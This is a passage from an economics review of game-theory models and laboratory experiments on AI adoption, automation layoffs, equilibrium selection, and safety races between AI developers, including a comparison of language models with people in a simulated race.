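Late adopters may also gain less, as in the table's example of four firms when closure is not a threat. In Katz and Shapiro's model, each additional user adds less network benefit than the one before, until the benefit levels off. A firm can also wait while others make the early mistakes, which makes adopting later more attractive but gives it a reason not to go first.

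Private risk may grow with capability, and then a better product can lead firms to use less of it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI, *a*, and how much to spend on defending it, *d*. Its profit is

(*c* + *m*)*a* − *a*²/2 − [*a*/(*a* + *d*)] × *bac* − *d*,

where *c* is the AI's capability, *m* is the firm's readiness to use it and *b* is the severity of a security breach. The first two terms are the productive benefit minus the cost of reorganizing work. The third is the chance of a breach times the damage, and the last is the spending on defence. Damage rises with capability because firms often give more capable systems wider access to data and more authority to act.

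If the firm chooses its defence optimally and *bc* is above 1, its best level of deployment is *c* + *m* + 1 − 2√(*bc*). As capability *c* rises, the security burden grows faster than the productive benefit until *c* reaches *b*, so deployment falls up to that point and rises afterwards. Choi compares an old system with a capability of 0.5 and a frontier system with a capability of 2. Breach severity is based on IBM's figures for average breach costs, scaled so that the global average is 1. The other numbers are illustrative.

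| Industry | Breach severity | Firm's value with old system | Firm's value with frontier system | Upgrade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.30 | 3.42 | Yes |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 1.86 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.76 | 1.69 | No |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.50 | No |

These firms decide alone, and Choi notes that a firm that refuses to upgrade could change its decision if rivals upgrade. In the table, the financial firm would upgrade if keeping the old system cost it more than 0.07 in lost business, while the healthcare firm would hold out until the loss passed 0.63. If that loss equalled the share of rivals that had upgraded, their thresholds would be 7% and 63% of rivals. Growing private risk thus raises thresholds, but firms hold back only where that risk outweighs the pressure from rivals.

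Firms can reduce the damage from a breach by limiting what an AI system can access. Once *b* falls to 1 or below, greater capability no longer reduces deployment, so better controls also remove a reason to hold back. A firm's own caution also doesn't fully protect others. If a breach at the financial firm hurts outsiders as much as it hurts the firm, the firm prefers a deployment of 1.84, while a regulator who could limit only deployment would choose 0.26.

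### Adoption that stops halfway

In *The partial adoption trap*, Ercole (2026) studies a case where full adoption would be better. Doctors can reject an AI tool, use it partially or adopt it fully by reorganizing their work around it. An AI scribe, for example, saves a doctor time on notes, but a clinic can see more patients only if enough doctors also change their appointment patterns. Partial use is worthwhile for doctors whatever their colleagues do, so rejection is unstable. Full adoption is more disruptive and is worthwhile only if enough others do the same.

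Suppose a doctor personally gains 3 more from partial use than from full adoption, and a doctor's share of the full benefit of reorganization is 6. A partial user contributes a fifth as much to reorganization as a full adopter, and half the benefit appears when effective adoption, which counts partial users at that lower weight, reaches 60%. The tipping point is then 50% full adopters, because 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Ercole assumes that doctors imitate colleagues who are doing better, so they drift toward partial use below 50% and toward full adoption above it. If they expect the hospital to pass on a benefit of at most 2.5, full adoption is never better for them, because 2.5 is less than the 3 they would give up.

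Peer pressure can deepen the trap if doctors who reorganize their work stand out among colleagues who have not. Ercole therefore recommends making an enforceable promise to share the gains and preparing the medical culture before offering any individual incentives. Subsidies should then help whole teams adopt together, and practical support should be concentrated in the period after they pass the threshold. In the model, the cost of full adoption falls during that period and never rises again, so a failed attempt can make the next one easier unless it destroys trust faster than it lowers the cost.

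Ercole has not fitted the model to data, so the tipping point in any real hospital is unknown. The model shows how an intermediate option can undermine complete restraint without leading to full adoption. In the partial equilibrium, a survey that counted everyone who used the tool would show 100% adoption, although almost nobody had reorganized their work.

### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a problem that can look like tipping but has no tipping point. Firms replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and all firms lose sales. An example with seven identical firms uses the authors' illustrative values, with one worker's wage as the unit of money. AI does a worker's job for 0.3, so each replacement saves 0.7 before any extra cost. Jobs get harder to automate as a firm automates more, and the extra cost of automating the next job equals the fraction of the firm's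 jobs already automated.

Dismissed workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on these firms' products. Each dismissal therefore costs the seven firms 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 in sales. They share sales equally, so the firm that dismissed the worker bears only a seventh of the loss, or 0.05. Each firm keeps automating until the extra cost reaches 0.7 − 0.05, which happens when 65% of jobs are automated. If the firms counted the whole loss, they would stop at 0.7 − 0.35, or 35%. Compared with having no AI, each firm's profit is higher by 6.1% of its original wage bill at 35% automation, but by only 1.6% at 65%.

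Rivals' layoffs reduce a firm's sales by the same amount however many workers it dismisses itself, so they don't affect its choice, and its response slope is zero. Even if the other six firms were certain to stop at 35%, the seventh would still automate 65%. Automating 65% is therefore a dominant strategy, and assuring a firm that its rivals will hold back would not lead it to automate less.

Each remedy can be tested in the same example.

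| Remedy | Share of jobs firms automate | Share that maximizes joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Giving all profits to workers | 61% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises recovered income from 30% to 65% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Agreement among four of the seven firms | 50% for members, 65% for others | 35% |
| Tax of 0.3 on each automated job | 35% | 35% |

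A basic income raises sales by the same amount whatever a firm does, and a profit tax takes the same proportion at every level of automation, so neither changes a firm's best level of automation. Retraining halves the gap by making layoffs less harmful. The four-firm agreement attracts no outsiders, and each member would earn more by breaking it, but in a group with a tipping point, a large enough coalition would lead the others to join. Only the tax on automation closes the gap, because it charges a firm for the six sevenths of the lost sales that fall on its rivals.

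The model is deliberately simple, with one industry and one period, and its clean result depends on firms sharing sales equally. When the authors let AI raise output as well, so that firms can take sales from each other, over-automation gets worse and the tax has to be higher. Still, as with the four firms earlier, this competition creates a tipping point only if falling behind threatens a firm's survival. If the authors are right, profits should fall during mass layoffs, but they say layoffs have not yet been large enough to test this.

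### Does AI development have the same structure?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* makes a similar argument about AI development. Dasdan begins with firms that use productivity gains to expand output, even though they and their workers would all be better off with shorter hours. Dasdan argues that AI developers are in a similar position, because racing gives a developer a decisive lead if its rivals hold back and keeps it from falling permanently behind if they race. Racing would then be a dominant strategy, as automation is in the layoff model.

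The paper first appeared in December 2025, and a November 2026 revision corrected its main theorem and qualified this claim. If racing is dominant and everyone would prefer joint restraint, universal racing is the only equilibrium. The reverse holds only for identical actors, because when actors differ, universal racing can be the only equilibrium even if racing is not dominant for all of them. For AI, the paper now describes dominance as "argued, not derived" and acknowledges that the problem may be an assurance problem.

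Dasdan also scores the severity of such problems using his own ratings, giving AI governance 3,981 and climate change, nuclear rivalry and bank runs 1,000 each. These scores cannot show whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because one component measures how strongly an actor wants to defect when others defect, which is high in both.

That again depends on the payoff to a lone adopter. Dasdan argues that everyone would benefit from restraint because a hasty winner might lose control of its own system. But the same risk lowers that payoff, so developers who believed the argument would have little reason to race while their rivals held back.

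## Which of two stable outcomes actors settle on

If racing is not a dominant strategy, AI developers may be in an assurance game, where everyone prefers the restraint equilibrium. They may still fail to reach it, because each must guess what the others will do.

### The better outcome and the safer one

In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to compare equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player does better in it. It risk-dominates the other if it is the safer bet for players who are unsure what the others will do. When two players are in identical positions, the risk-dominant choice is the one with the higher average payoff if the rival is equally likely to make either choice. In the assurance table, holding back averages −5 and adopting averages −4, so adoption is risk dominant even though restraint is payoff dominant.

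Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, illustrate the conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance with a bet. You win $10,000 if a second person accepts a similar bet, but lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both people do best if both accept, but accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90% sure the other person will too. Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even if they could talk to each other first. Harsanyi and Selten still ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though they recognized that their justification was questionable. *General Social Agents* (2025) notes that game theorists have no universally agreed rule for choosing between equilibria.

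The two numerical examples from Katzke and Futerman give opposite results under the equal-chance test. In their payoff table, a state expects 5 from holding back and 1.5 from racing, so restraint is both better and safer. In their other example, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too, so racing is risk dominant. Their case for restraint is much stronger if the payoff table is closer to the truth.

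The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has a similar gap. If each company must either always play safe or always play unsafe, then both playing safe and both playing unsafe are equilibria when the largest private risk is between about 52% and 92%. The paper's payoffs imply that safe development becomes risk dominant only above 66%. Between 52% and 66%, both companies would do better if both played safe, but unsafe play is the better choice for a company that thinks the other is equally likely to play either way.

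Shared harm changes the risk-dominance calculation. In the earlier example, one adopter is enough to harm everyone, and a lone holdout also loses 6 in position. Restraint is risk dominant in that example if the harm exceeds 6.

Talking beforehand may not determine which outcome the actors reach. In the assurance table, an adopter gets −4 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by persuading the rival to hold back, which makes a promise of restraint fairly believable. But in Katzke and Futerman's table, a state that races gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if it doesn't. A state that intends to race therefore has a reason to promise restraint anyway, and its promise is weak evidence of what it will do. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that agreements are fragile in games like this, and Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found experimental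 support for his argument.

### How small doubts can select an outcome

Carlsson and van Damme gave a reason for the equal-chance test in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In a global game, each player sees the payoffs with some error and must guess what the others have seen. Carlsson and van Damme proved that when such a game has two players and two choices, the players' reasoning leads them to the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors become very small. In *Global Games* (2000), Morris and Shin describe how this works in large groups.

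The many-actor example shows the steps. Suppose that every actor has the same risk cost *h*, so that adopting brings each of them a gain of

2 − *h* + 10*x*.

If *h* is below 2, adopting is best even when nobody else adopts. If *h* is above 12, holding back is best even when everyone else adopts. In between, there are two stable outcomes if everyone knows *h* exactly.

Now suppose each actor has only its own estimate of *h*, with a random error of standard deviation 0.5, and no actor had any prior information about *h*. An actor with an estimate below 2 adopts whatever the others do. An actor with an estimate of 2.1 would prefer that everyone hold back, but it expects about 44% of the others to have estimates below 2 and to adopt. It would lose 4.4 by holding back and only 0.1 by adopting, so it adopts too.

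Everyone can work this out, so actors with slightly higher estimates now expect more adopters, and some of them adopt too. The same reasoning applies downward from 12. Actors with estimates just below 12 expect nearly half of the others to hold back, so some of them hold back too.

| Rounds of reasoning | Adopt if the estimate is below | Hold back if the estimate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
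| 1 | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Very many | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The two limits meet at 7 because an actor exactly at the cut-off knows roughly how large the danger is, but not whether the others' estimates are higher or lower than its own. In a group of five, its estimate is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest, so the number of others who see less danger and adopt is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. In a large group, every adoption share is equally likely. The average share is one half, so the expected gain from adopting is 2 − *h* + 5, which is zero when *h* is 7.

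If *h* is 6 for everyone, the gain is 2 − 6 + 5 = 1, so adoption is selected and everyone gets −4 instead of the 0 from universal restraint. Restraint is selected only if *h* is above 7, although everyone would be better off with it whenever *h* is above 2. Morris and Shin likewise conclude that players in such games often miss the outcome that is best for all of them unless they have some further help.

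The cut-off is the gain from adopting plus half of what a lone holdout loses. If that loss were 20 instead of 10, actors would adopt at any danger below 12. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports a similar worry from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that government officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

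Katzke and Futerman argue that two rational states could trust each other if each knew that the other was rational. The global game is a counterexample, since its players are perfectly rational and still adopt when *h* is 6. The players' reasoning starts from the possibility that someone finds adopting best whatever the others do. Some people in the AI debate believe this about racing, and *Against racing to AGI* was written to answer them. A government that doesn't share this view may still race because it suspects that its rival suspects that somebody holds it.

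### Few developers and deep disagreement

In Morris and Shin's basic example, the cut-off is the same for two players as for a very large group because each adopter adds the same pressure. If a single adopter is instead enough to make every holdout lose the full 10, an actor at the cut-off sees only a one-in-*n* chance that all the others will hold back, where *n* is the size of the group. Two developers then settle on restraint above 7, five above 10 and ten above 11. Having few developers makes restraint easier in this case, but five are already much harder to coordinate than two.

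These figures also depend on the selection theory. Van Damme and Carlsson compare global games with three other theories, including Harsanyi and Selten's version of risk dominance for larger groups. All four give a cut-off of 7 for two players, but for the five developers they give 7, 9.2, 10 and 11.4. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that small errors still select one outcome when there are more players and more choices, but that outcome may depend on fine details of the errors.

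It also matters whether actors are unsure about the same thing. Van Damme and Carlsson imagine hunters who may each come across a hare, independently of the others. In the five-developer case, suppose everyone knows *h* is 6, but each developer independently has a 5% chance of some private reason to adopt anyway, such as running out of money. The other four all hold back with a probability of about 81%, so a developer loses 1.9 on average by holding back, compared with 4 by adopting. Restraint and adoption both remain equilibria. Doubts about a rival's finances therefore undermine restraint less than doubts about a shared danger, because they do not set off the same chain of reasoning.

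AI developers' estimates of the danger differ widely, unlike those in the version with tiny errors. If *h* is really 6 and the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the cut-off is still 7, but only about 63% of actors have estimates below it and adopt at first. If the holdouts then see how many have adopted, they can infer that the danger is about 6, and they gain 2 − 6 + 6.3 = 2.3 by joining.

That inference assumes people differ only because they have seen different evidence. But much of the disagreement about AI has persisted through years of public debate, and developers know roughly where they stand in it. A developer that puts the danger at 8 would hold back if it thought every adoption share equally likely. But if it knows it is unusually worried, and so expects 80% of the others to adopt, it gains 2 − 8 + 8 = 2 from adopting and does so. The most cautious developers may therefore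 be less willing to hold back than the uniform rule implies, and the least cautious may be more willing.

### Public information and common knowledge

Actors also share some information, which influences their choices more than its accuracy alone would. Suppose a public report estimates *h* with a standard deviation of 2, while each actor's private estimate has a standard deviation of 1. Morris and Shin's formula still gives a single cut-off for the estimate an actor forms by combining the two. If the report's estimate is 6, actors adopt unless their combined estimate is above about 9.3. If it is 8, they hold back unless their combined estimate is below about 4.7. An actor with a combined estimate of 7 would therefore adopt in the first case and hold back in the second, because each actor knows that the others have read the same report.

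A more precise report can bring both equilibria back. If it estimates the danger at 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as that of the private estimates, nearly everyone adopts in one equilibrium and nearly everyone holds back in another. Actors can now predict each other's choices well enough to coordinate on either.

Public information often comes from the actors themselves. In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning let people observe a market price or a rough measure of what everyone else is doing. Better private information makes the price or measure more informative, so it can restore several equilibria instead of removing them. Hellwig, in *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium*, also finds that several equilibria can survive if there is some valuable public information. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin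 (2007) list this among the criticisms of the global games approach, along with the difficulty of identifying the noisy signals in real life.

The uniform rule probably exaggerates how certain adoption is when *h* is 6, because AI developers closely watch each other's releases, test results and share prices. Secrecy would make the rule more accurate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and hinder public debate about the dangers, which would also make it harder for rivals to predict whether the others will hold back.

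A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If an auditor separately persuaded the head of every laboratory that the danger was 8, this would not be common knowledge, and each might still adopt for fear that the others remained unconvinced. Announcing the finding publicly would remove that fear. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, Chwe describes a soap opera that influenced villagers when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, where everyone knew that others were hearing it too. In an experiment in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, people were more willing to attempt risky cooperation when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs than when each had learned them privately.

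Common knowledge of the danger makes joint restraint possible but not certain. If executives and officials keep announcing that a race is under way, that becomes common knowledge too.

### Expectations and first moves

In a global game, everyone moves at once, but firms and states usually move at different times. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) study service firms that either keep teams of specialists or replace much of their work with AI. A firm with a team keeps more of each dollar of sales but must pay salaries even when business is slow. Employees spend some of those salaries on other local firms' services, so keeping a team can be worthwhile only if enough other firms do the same. There can then be two stable outcomes, unlike in the layoff trap, and every firm earns more in the one where firms keep their teams.

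In Banerjee and Wang's model, firms reorganize at different times and look ahead. Starting from the same number of surviving teams, they may all rebuild because they expect demand to recover, or all automate because they expect it to shrink. The current adoption share therefore does not always determine which outcome they reach. In a version with random changes in profits and no cost of switching, firms settle on one outcome if they can revise their choices often. Better AI can shift that outcome to automation even while keeping teams is still an equilibrium with higher profits.

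A visible first move can settle what each developer expects the other to do. In the assurance table, suppose that one developer chooses first, its rival sees the choice, and neither can change its choice later. The rival does best by matching the first developer. If the first holds back, for example, the rival gets 0 by holding back too and −4 by adopting. The first developer is therefore choosing between 0 for both and −4 for both, so it holds back even though adoption is risk dominant.

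The first mover will hold back only if the chance that its rival would adopt regardless is below 0.4. The limit is the same when both choose at once, but there it applies to a much broader risk, which includes the chance that a rival who prefers joint restraint will adopt out of fear.

Early moves can also coordinate a large group. *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (2026) analyses a two-stage game in which late movers see what share of the group acted early. In the equilibrium it derives for very large groups, late movers can infer the true state of the world from that share, and they all join if joint action can succeed. For this to work with AI, developers would need visible ways to show restraint, such as closing a project or letting outsiders inspect their computers.

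Adoption is easier to see and harder to reverse than restraint. Google knew immediately that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, but a developer that appears to be holding back may be training a model in secret or may change its mind next month. A first move toward restraint works only if rivals can verify it and expect it to last at least until they have made their own choice. Katzke and Futerman suggest that verification between states might matter most at the start, because each side's trust would grow as it saw the other keep to an agreement.

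## What laboratory experiments show about tipping and racing

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually see an industry tip once, if at all, and have to guess what each company stood to gain. In an experiment, they set the payoffs and can test many similar groups, but the choices are simple and the stakes are small.

### Overturning a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired people at random, showed both partners the same picture of a face and asked each to type a name for it. Each partner earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's answer, but every group soon settled on a single name.

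Confederates of the researchers then began typing a different name and stuck to it. In the five groups where they made up less than 25% of the members, the old name survived, and by the last round only 6% of the other participants, on average, were using the new one. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other participants switched. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, but ten groups are too few to locate the tipping point precisely.

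People in this game do best to use the name most others use, which implies a threshold of one half. A quarter can be enough because people judge from a limited memory. In the researchers' model, each person picks the name they have met most often in about their last 12 encounters, a rule that correctly predicts about 80% of the participants' choices. If a quarter of the group is committed to the new name, about one in 70 such memories will contain mostly the new name by chance, compared with about one in 1,500 if only 15% are committed. The people with those memories switch, so others meet the new name more often and some of them switch too. Longer memories are less likely to contain mostly the new name by chance, so the committed minority has to be larger, about 40% in simulations where people remember 100 encounters.

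### Why a quarter is not a general rule

In the experiment, matching on either name was worth the same. If matching on the new name was worth twice as much as matching on the old one, a person would do best to switch once a third of their partners used it. If the old name was worth twice as much, the threshold would be two thirds. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, simulated such preferences and found that a committed minority of less than 10% could overturn the old convention when the new one was worth twice as much. They did not test this with people.

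Adopting and holding back almost never have equal payoffs, and a mismatch can hurt one side much more than the other, as in the assurance table. In the worked example with many actors, the critical share fell from 67% to 10% as adopting became more profitable. We therefore can't use the one-quarter figure to estimate how many AI developers it would take to tip the rest, and Centola and colleagues warn that they do not expect it to be universal.

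The critical share can vary widely even when payoffs are equal. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar game played by AI agents. Two agents each choose a word, earn 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't, and remember only their last three encounters. The researchers measured how likely four open-weight language models were to choose each word after every possible history. They then used a mathematical model to calculate what very large populations of such agents would do.

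The language models favor some words over others, so the critical share depends on which word is established and which one the committed group promotes. Among agents running a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% can replace "sadness" with "joy", but reversing the change takes more than 63%. No committed group, whatever its size, can move these agents directly from "anticipation" to "trust".

Committed agents can make that last change in two steps, first promoting an intermediate word until the population adopts it and then promoting the word they want. Sometimes they can switch earlier, once the intermediate word has unsettled the old one. Among agents running a Qwen model, a committed minority of 14% can replace "sadness" with "fear" by briefly promoting "surprise" first, whereas promoting "fear" from the start takes 17%. If they switch too late, the population gets stuck on "surprise".

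Such shortcuts are rare, with fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word requiring less total commitment than the direct route. Still, the study shows that a group's resistance to one direct challenge doesn't prove that the group is stable. Because all the words earn agents the same reward, it doesn't show that agents would abandon a convention that served them better than the alternatives.

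### Why harmful norms persist

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested a threshold model with unequal payoffs. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, most of them with 20 members. In each period, students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Each student then had a chance in every period of coming to prefer green, until everyone did. Two students who chose different colors each paid a penalty, which was larger for a student whose color was rarer in the society, so the first people to choose green paid the most.

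If *b* is the benefit of choosing one's preferred color and *p* is the largest possible penalty, the society's tipping threshold is

0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*.

Once the share of people choosing green reaches a threshold, even people who think their own choice won't influence anyone do better by switching to green. This threshold is 43% when the benefit is 14% of the penalty, and falls to 30% when the benefit is 40% of the penalty.

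Somebody has to move before the society reaches its threshold. In the model, people move earlier if they expect their choice to bring the change forward. Going first is worthwhile at a threshold of 30% for a person who expects to speed up the change by at least one and a half rounds, but at 43% the person must expect to speed it up by more than six. The researchers predicted that societies would nearly always change if their threshold was below about 35% and rarely if it was above.

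| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty for mismatching | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
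| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. It was wrong about one society, which kept blue with a threshold of only 23%. The researchers had fitted people's expectations to the experimental data, but the model also predicted well when they fitted it to half the conditions and applied it to the rest.

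The other five conditions show how much those expectations affect whether societies change. All five had the same 43% threshold as the baseline, yet 16 of their 30 societies changed, compared with none in the baseline. Someone who knew only the benefits and penalties would have expected almost none of the 30 to change.

Students in the baseline all knew how quickly preferences were shifting, but the blue norm survived because moving early was expensive. Most of those who did move early would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even when the society eventually changed. Early movers tended to be more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform.

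When participants could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, which made change harder. The researchers think participants wanted to avoid the costs of a transition. People were especially likely to raise the penalty after paying a large one. Companies that have been penalized for breaking with an industry's practice might likewise support stronger pressure to conform, whether the practice is restraint or adoption.

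The poll and the public information worked best because they helped people expect the same thing at the same time. Rewarding the earliest movers produced pioneers in every society, but only half the societies followed them, perhaps because the reward gave nothing to the slightly more hesitant people the pioneers needed to join them next. Faster feedback led to fewer attempts to start a change, since would-be pioneers quickly learned that most others were still choosing blue.

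Each condition had six societies, so the exact ranking of these policies is uncertain. A poll of AI developers would be less reliable than a poll of students choosing colors, because a developer that plans to adopt may claim to favor restraint.

### When one person can spoil the outcome

Restraint is harder to maintain if a single adopter is enough to ruin it. In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment with this structure, known as a minimum-effort game. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7 in each of ten rounds. Each round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number.

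Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Students earn the most, $1.30 each, if all choose 7, and 70 cents each if all choose 1. But 7 is also the riskiest choice, because a student who chooses it earns only 10 cents if anyone else chooses 1, whereas choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents.

All seven groups ended up at the worst equilibrium. The lowest number chosen in the first round was never above 4, and from the fourth round on it was 1 in every group. By contrast, 12 of 14 pairs who played together repeatedly reached the best outcome. Group size matters for the same reason as in the earlier example of five developers. If each person has a 95% chance of choosing 7, a player with 15 partners can be only 46% sure that nobody will choose less.

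There are more than two frontier AI developers, but fewer than there were people in each of these groups. They also have more ways than the students did to communicate and monitor each other. The experiment matches their situation more closely if one careless developer could cause the harm that the others are trying to prevent. If the harm would occur only after several developers adopted risky AI, the others could keep holding back even if one defected.

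### A catastrophe with a known or unknown threshold

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied that second kind of danger in an experiment on climate cooperation, published in 2012. Each member of a group of ten could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at 10 cents each, and up to ten expensive chips, at €1 each. Every contributed chip returned 5 cents to each member. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips in total, everyone lost €15. Members could make non-binding proposals and pledges beforehand.

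When everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips, the group faces a coordination problem. If the group would otherwise contribute exactly 150, a member who withholds an expensive chip saves 95 cents but loses €15. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the catastrophe, even when the size of the loss was uncertain.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the person who contributes it. With the 5-cent return included, contributing an expensive chip earns that person 20 cents but costs €1. The same chip earns the group as a whole €2. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all contributed more, but each person gains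 by withholding expensive chips.

By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. In a follow-up experiment published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied this range and found that behavior changed sharply around a dividing line. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow but almost never when it was wide.

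No one knows how many developers would have to build a dangerous capability, or how capable their systems would have to be, before a shared disaster became likely. Developers might therefore agree that a disaster is possible and still each conclude that their own restraint would barely reduce the risk. Better evidence about how bad the disaster would be might not help much if developers still didn't know what would trigger it.

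### People in a simulated AI race

The main analysis in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* covers 338 people recruited online, who played the two-company race with private risk described in the first section. Unsafe development brings faster progress and earns 1.4 points more than safe development in the current round, whatever the rival does. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Only a company that finishes first or ties for first can suffer the setback that wipes out its earnings. The risk of this setback increases with how often the company chose unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

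If players can only choose always safe or always unsafe play, they face an assurance game when the maximum risk *p* is between about 0.515 and 0.921. The 60% and 90% treatments both fall within this range. At the lower limit, unsafe play against a safe rival, worth 121.6 × (1 − *p*) points, earns the same 59 points as safe play. At the upper limit, unsafe play against an unsafe rival earns the same 5.4 points as safe play.

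If players can react to each other, one who plays unsafe in the first round and then copies the rival will finish half a step ahead of a rival who always plays safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that single unsafe move creates a 10% risk of a setback, but raises the player's expected score from 59 points to about 99. Once the paper allows such strategies, always playing safe is not an equilibrium in any treatment. In the 90% treatment, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other.

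Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected more safe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, people played unsafe about 56% of the time in both treatments. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how often they played unsafe, but that choice barely predicted it.

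The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing these results. People in it played unsafe 64% of the time from the second round on. The difference from the other treatments is barely significant in a simple comparison and not significant after controlling for players' age, sex, nationality and risk attitudes. The 10% group also played later and included a much larger proportion of South Africans, which confounds the comparison. Raising the maximum risk sixfold or ninefold had at most a modest effect.

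The paper's other findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the predictions had failed. The clearest is that people were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the simpler analyses, the odds of playing unsafe were about 2.3 or 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move, which is enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The association was weaker and just missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had originally planned, which accounts for some pairs being generally more inclined to play unsafe than others.

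The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is less consistent than the title implies. Race position was significant in only one of the four main analyses that included it, and only barely. That result applied to rounds after both players had played safe, in which players who were behind were more likely to play unsafe. Unsafe play also moves players ahead, so the effect of being ahead is hard to separate from an existing habit of playing unsafe. The paper acknowledges that none of these associations establishes a cause.

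If players do respond to a rival's move, unsafe play is a strategic complement, but the average response is too weak to create a tipping point. A rise in unsafe play from 50% to 70% is a response slope of about 0.2, well below the 1 that a tipping point requires. Some pairs may react much more strongly than average, and real companies may stand to lose more than a £2 prize by falling behind.

### Language models in the same race

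In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* compared seven language models with 340 people from that experiment. Over the first five rounds, the people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time.

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People and models can have similar averages but behave differently. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people behaved almost the same at 60% and 90%. People also differed from one another far more than repeated runs of most models did. The researchers sorted all the players' opening moves into 11 common patterns. People used all 11, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three.

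Instructions had a much larger effect on the models than personal attitudes had on people. Telling a model to play an executive with the greatest rather than the least appetite for risk raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. An AI agent's behavior in such a race may therefore depend heavily on its owner's instructions, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the models by safety.

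The researchers also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that was not among the seven, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. When the researchers showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%. The seven models may understand the game better, but their choices alone do not show whether they were weighing the risks or following a simpler habit.

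## What experiments with firms and parents show about AI adoption

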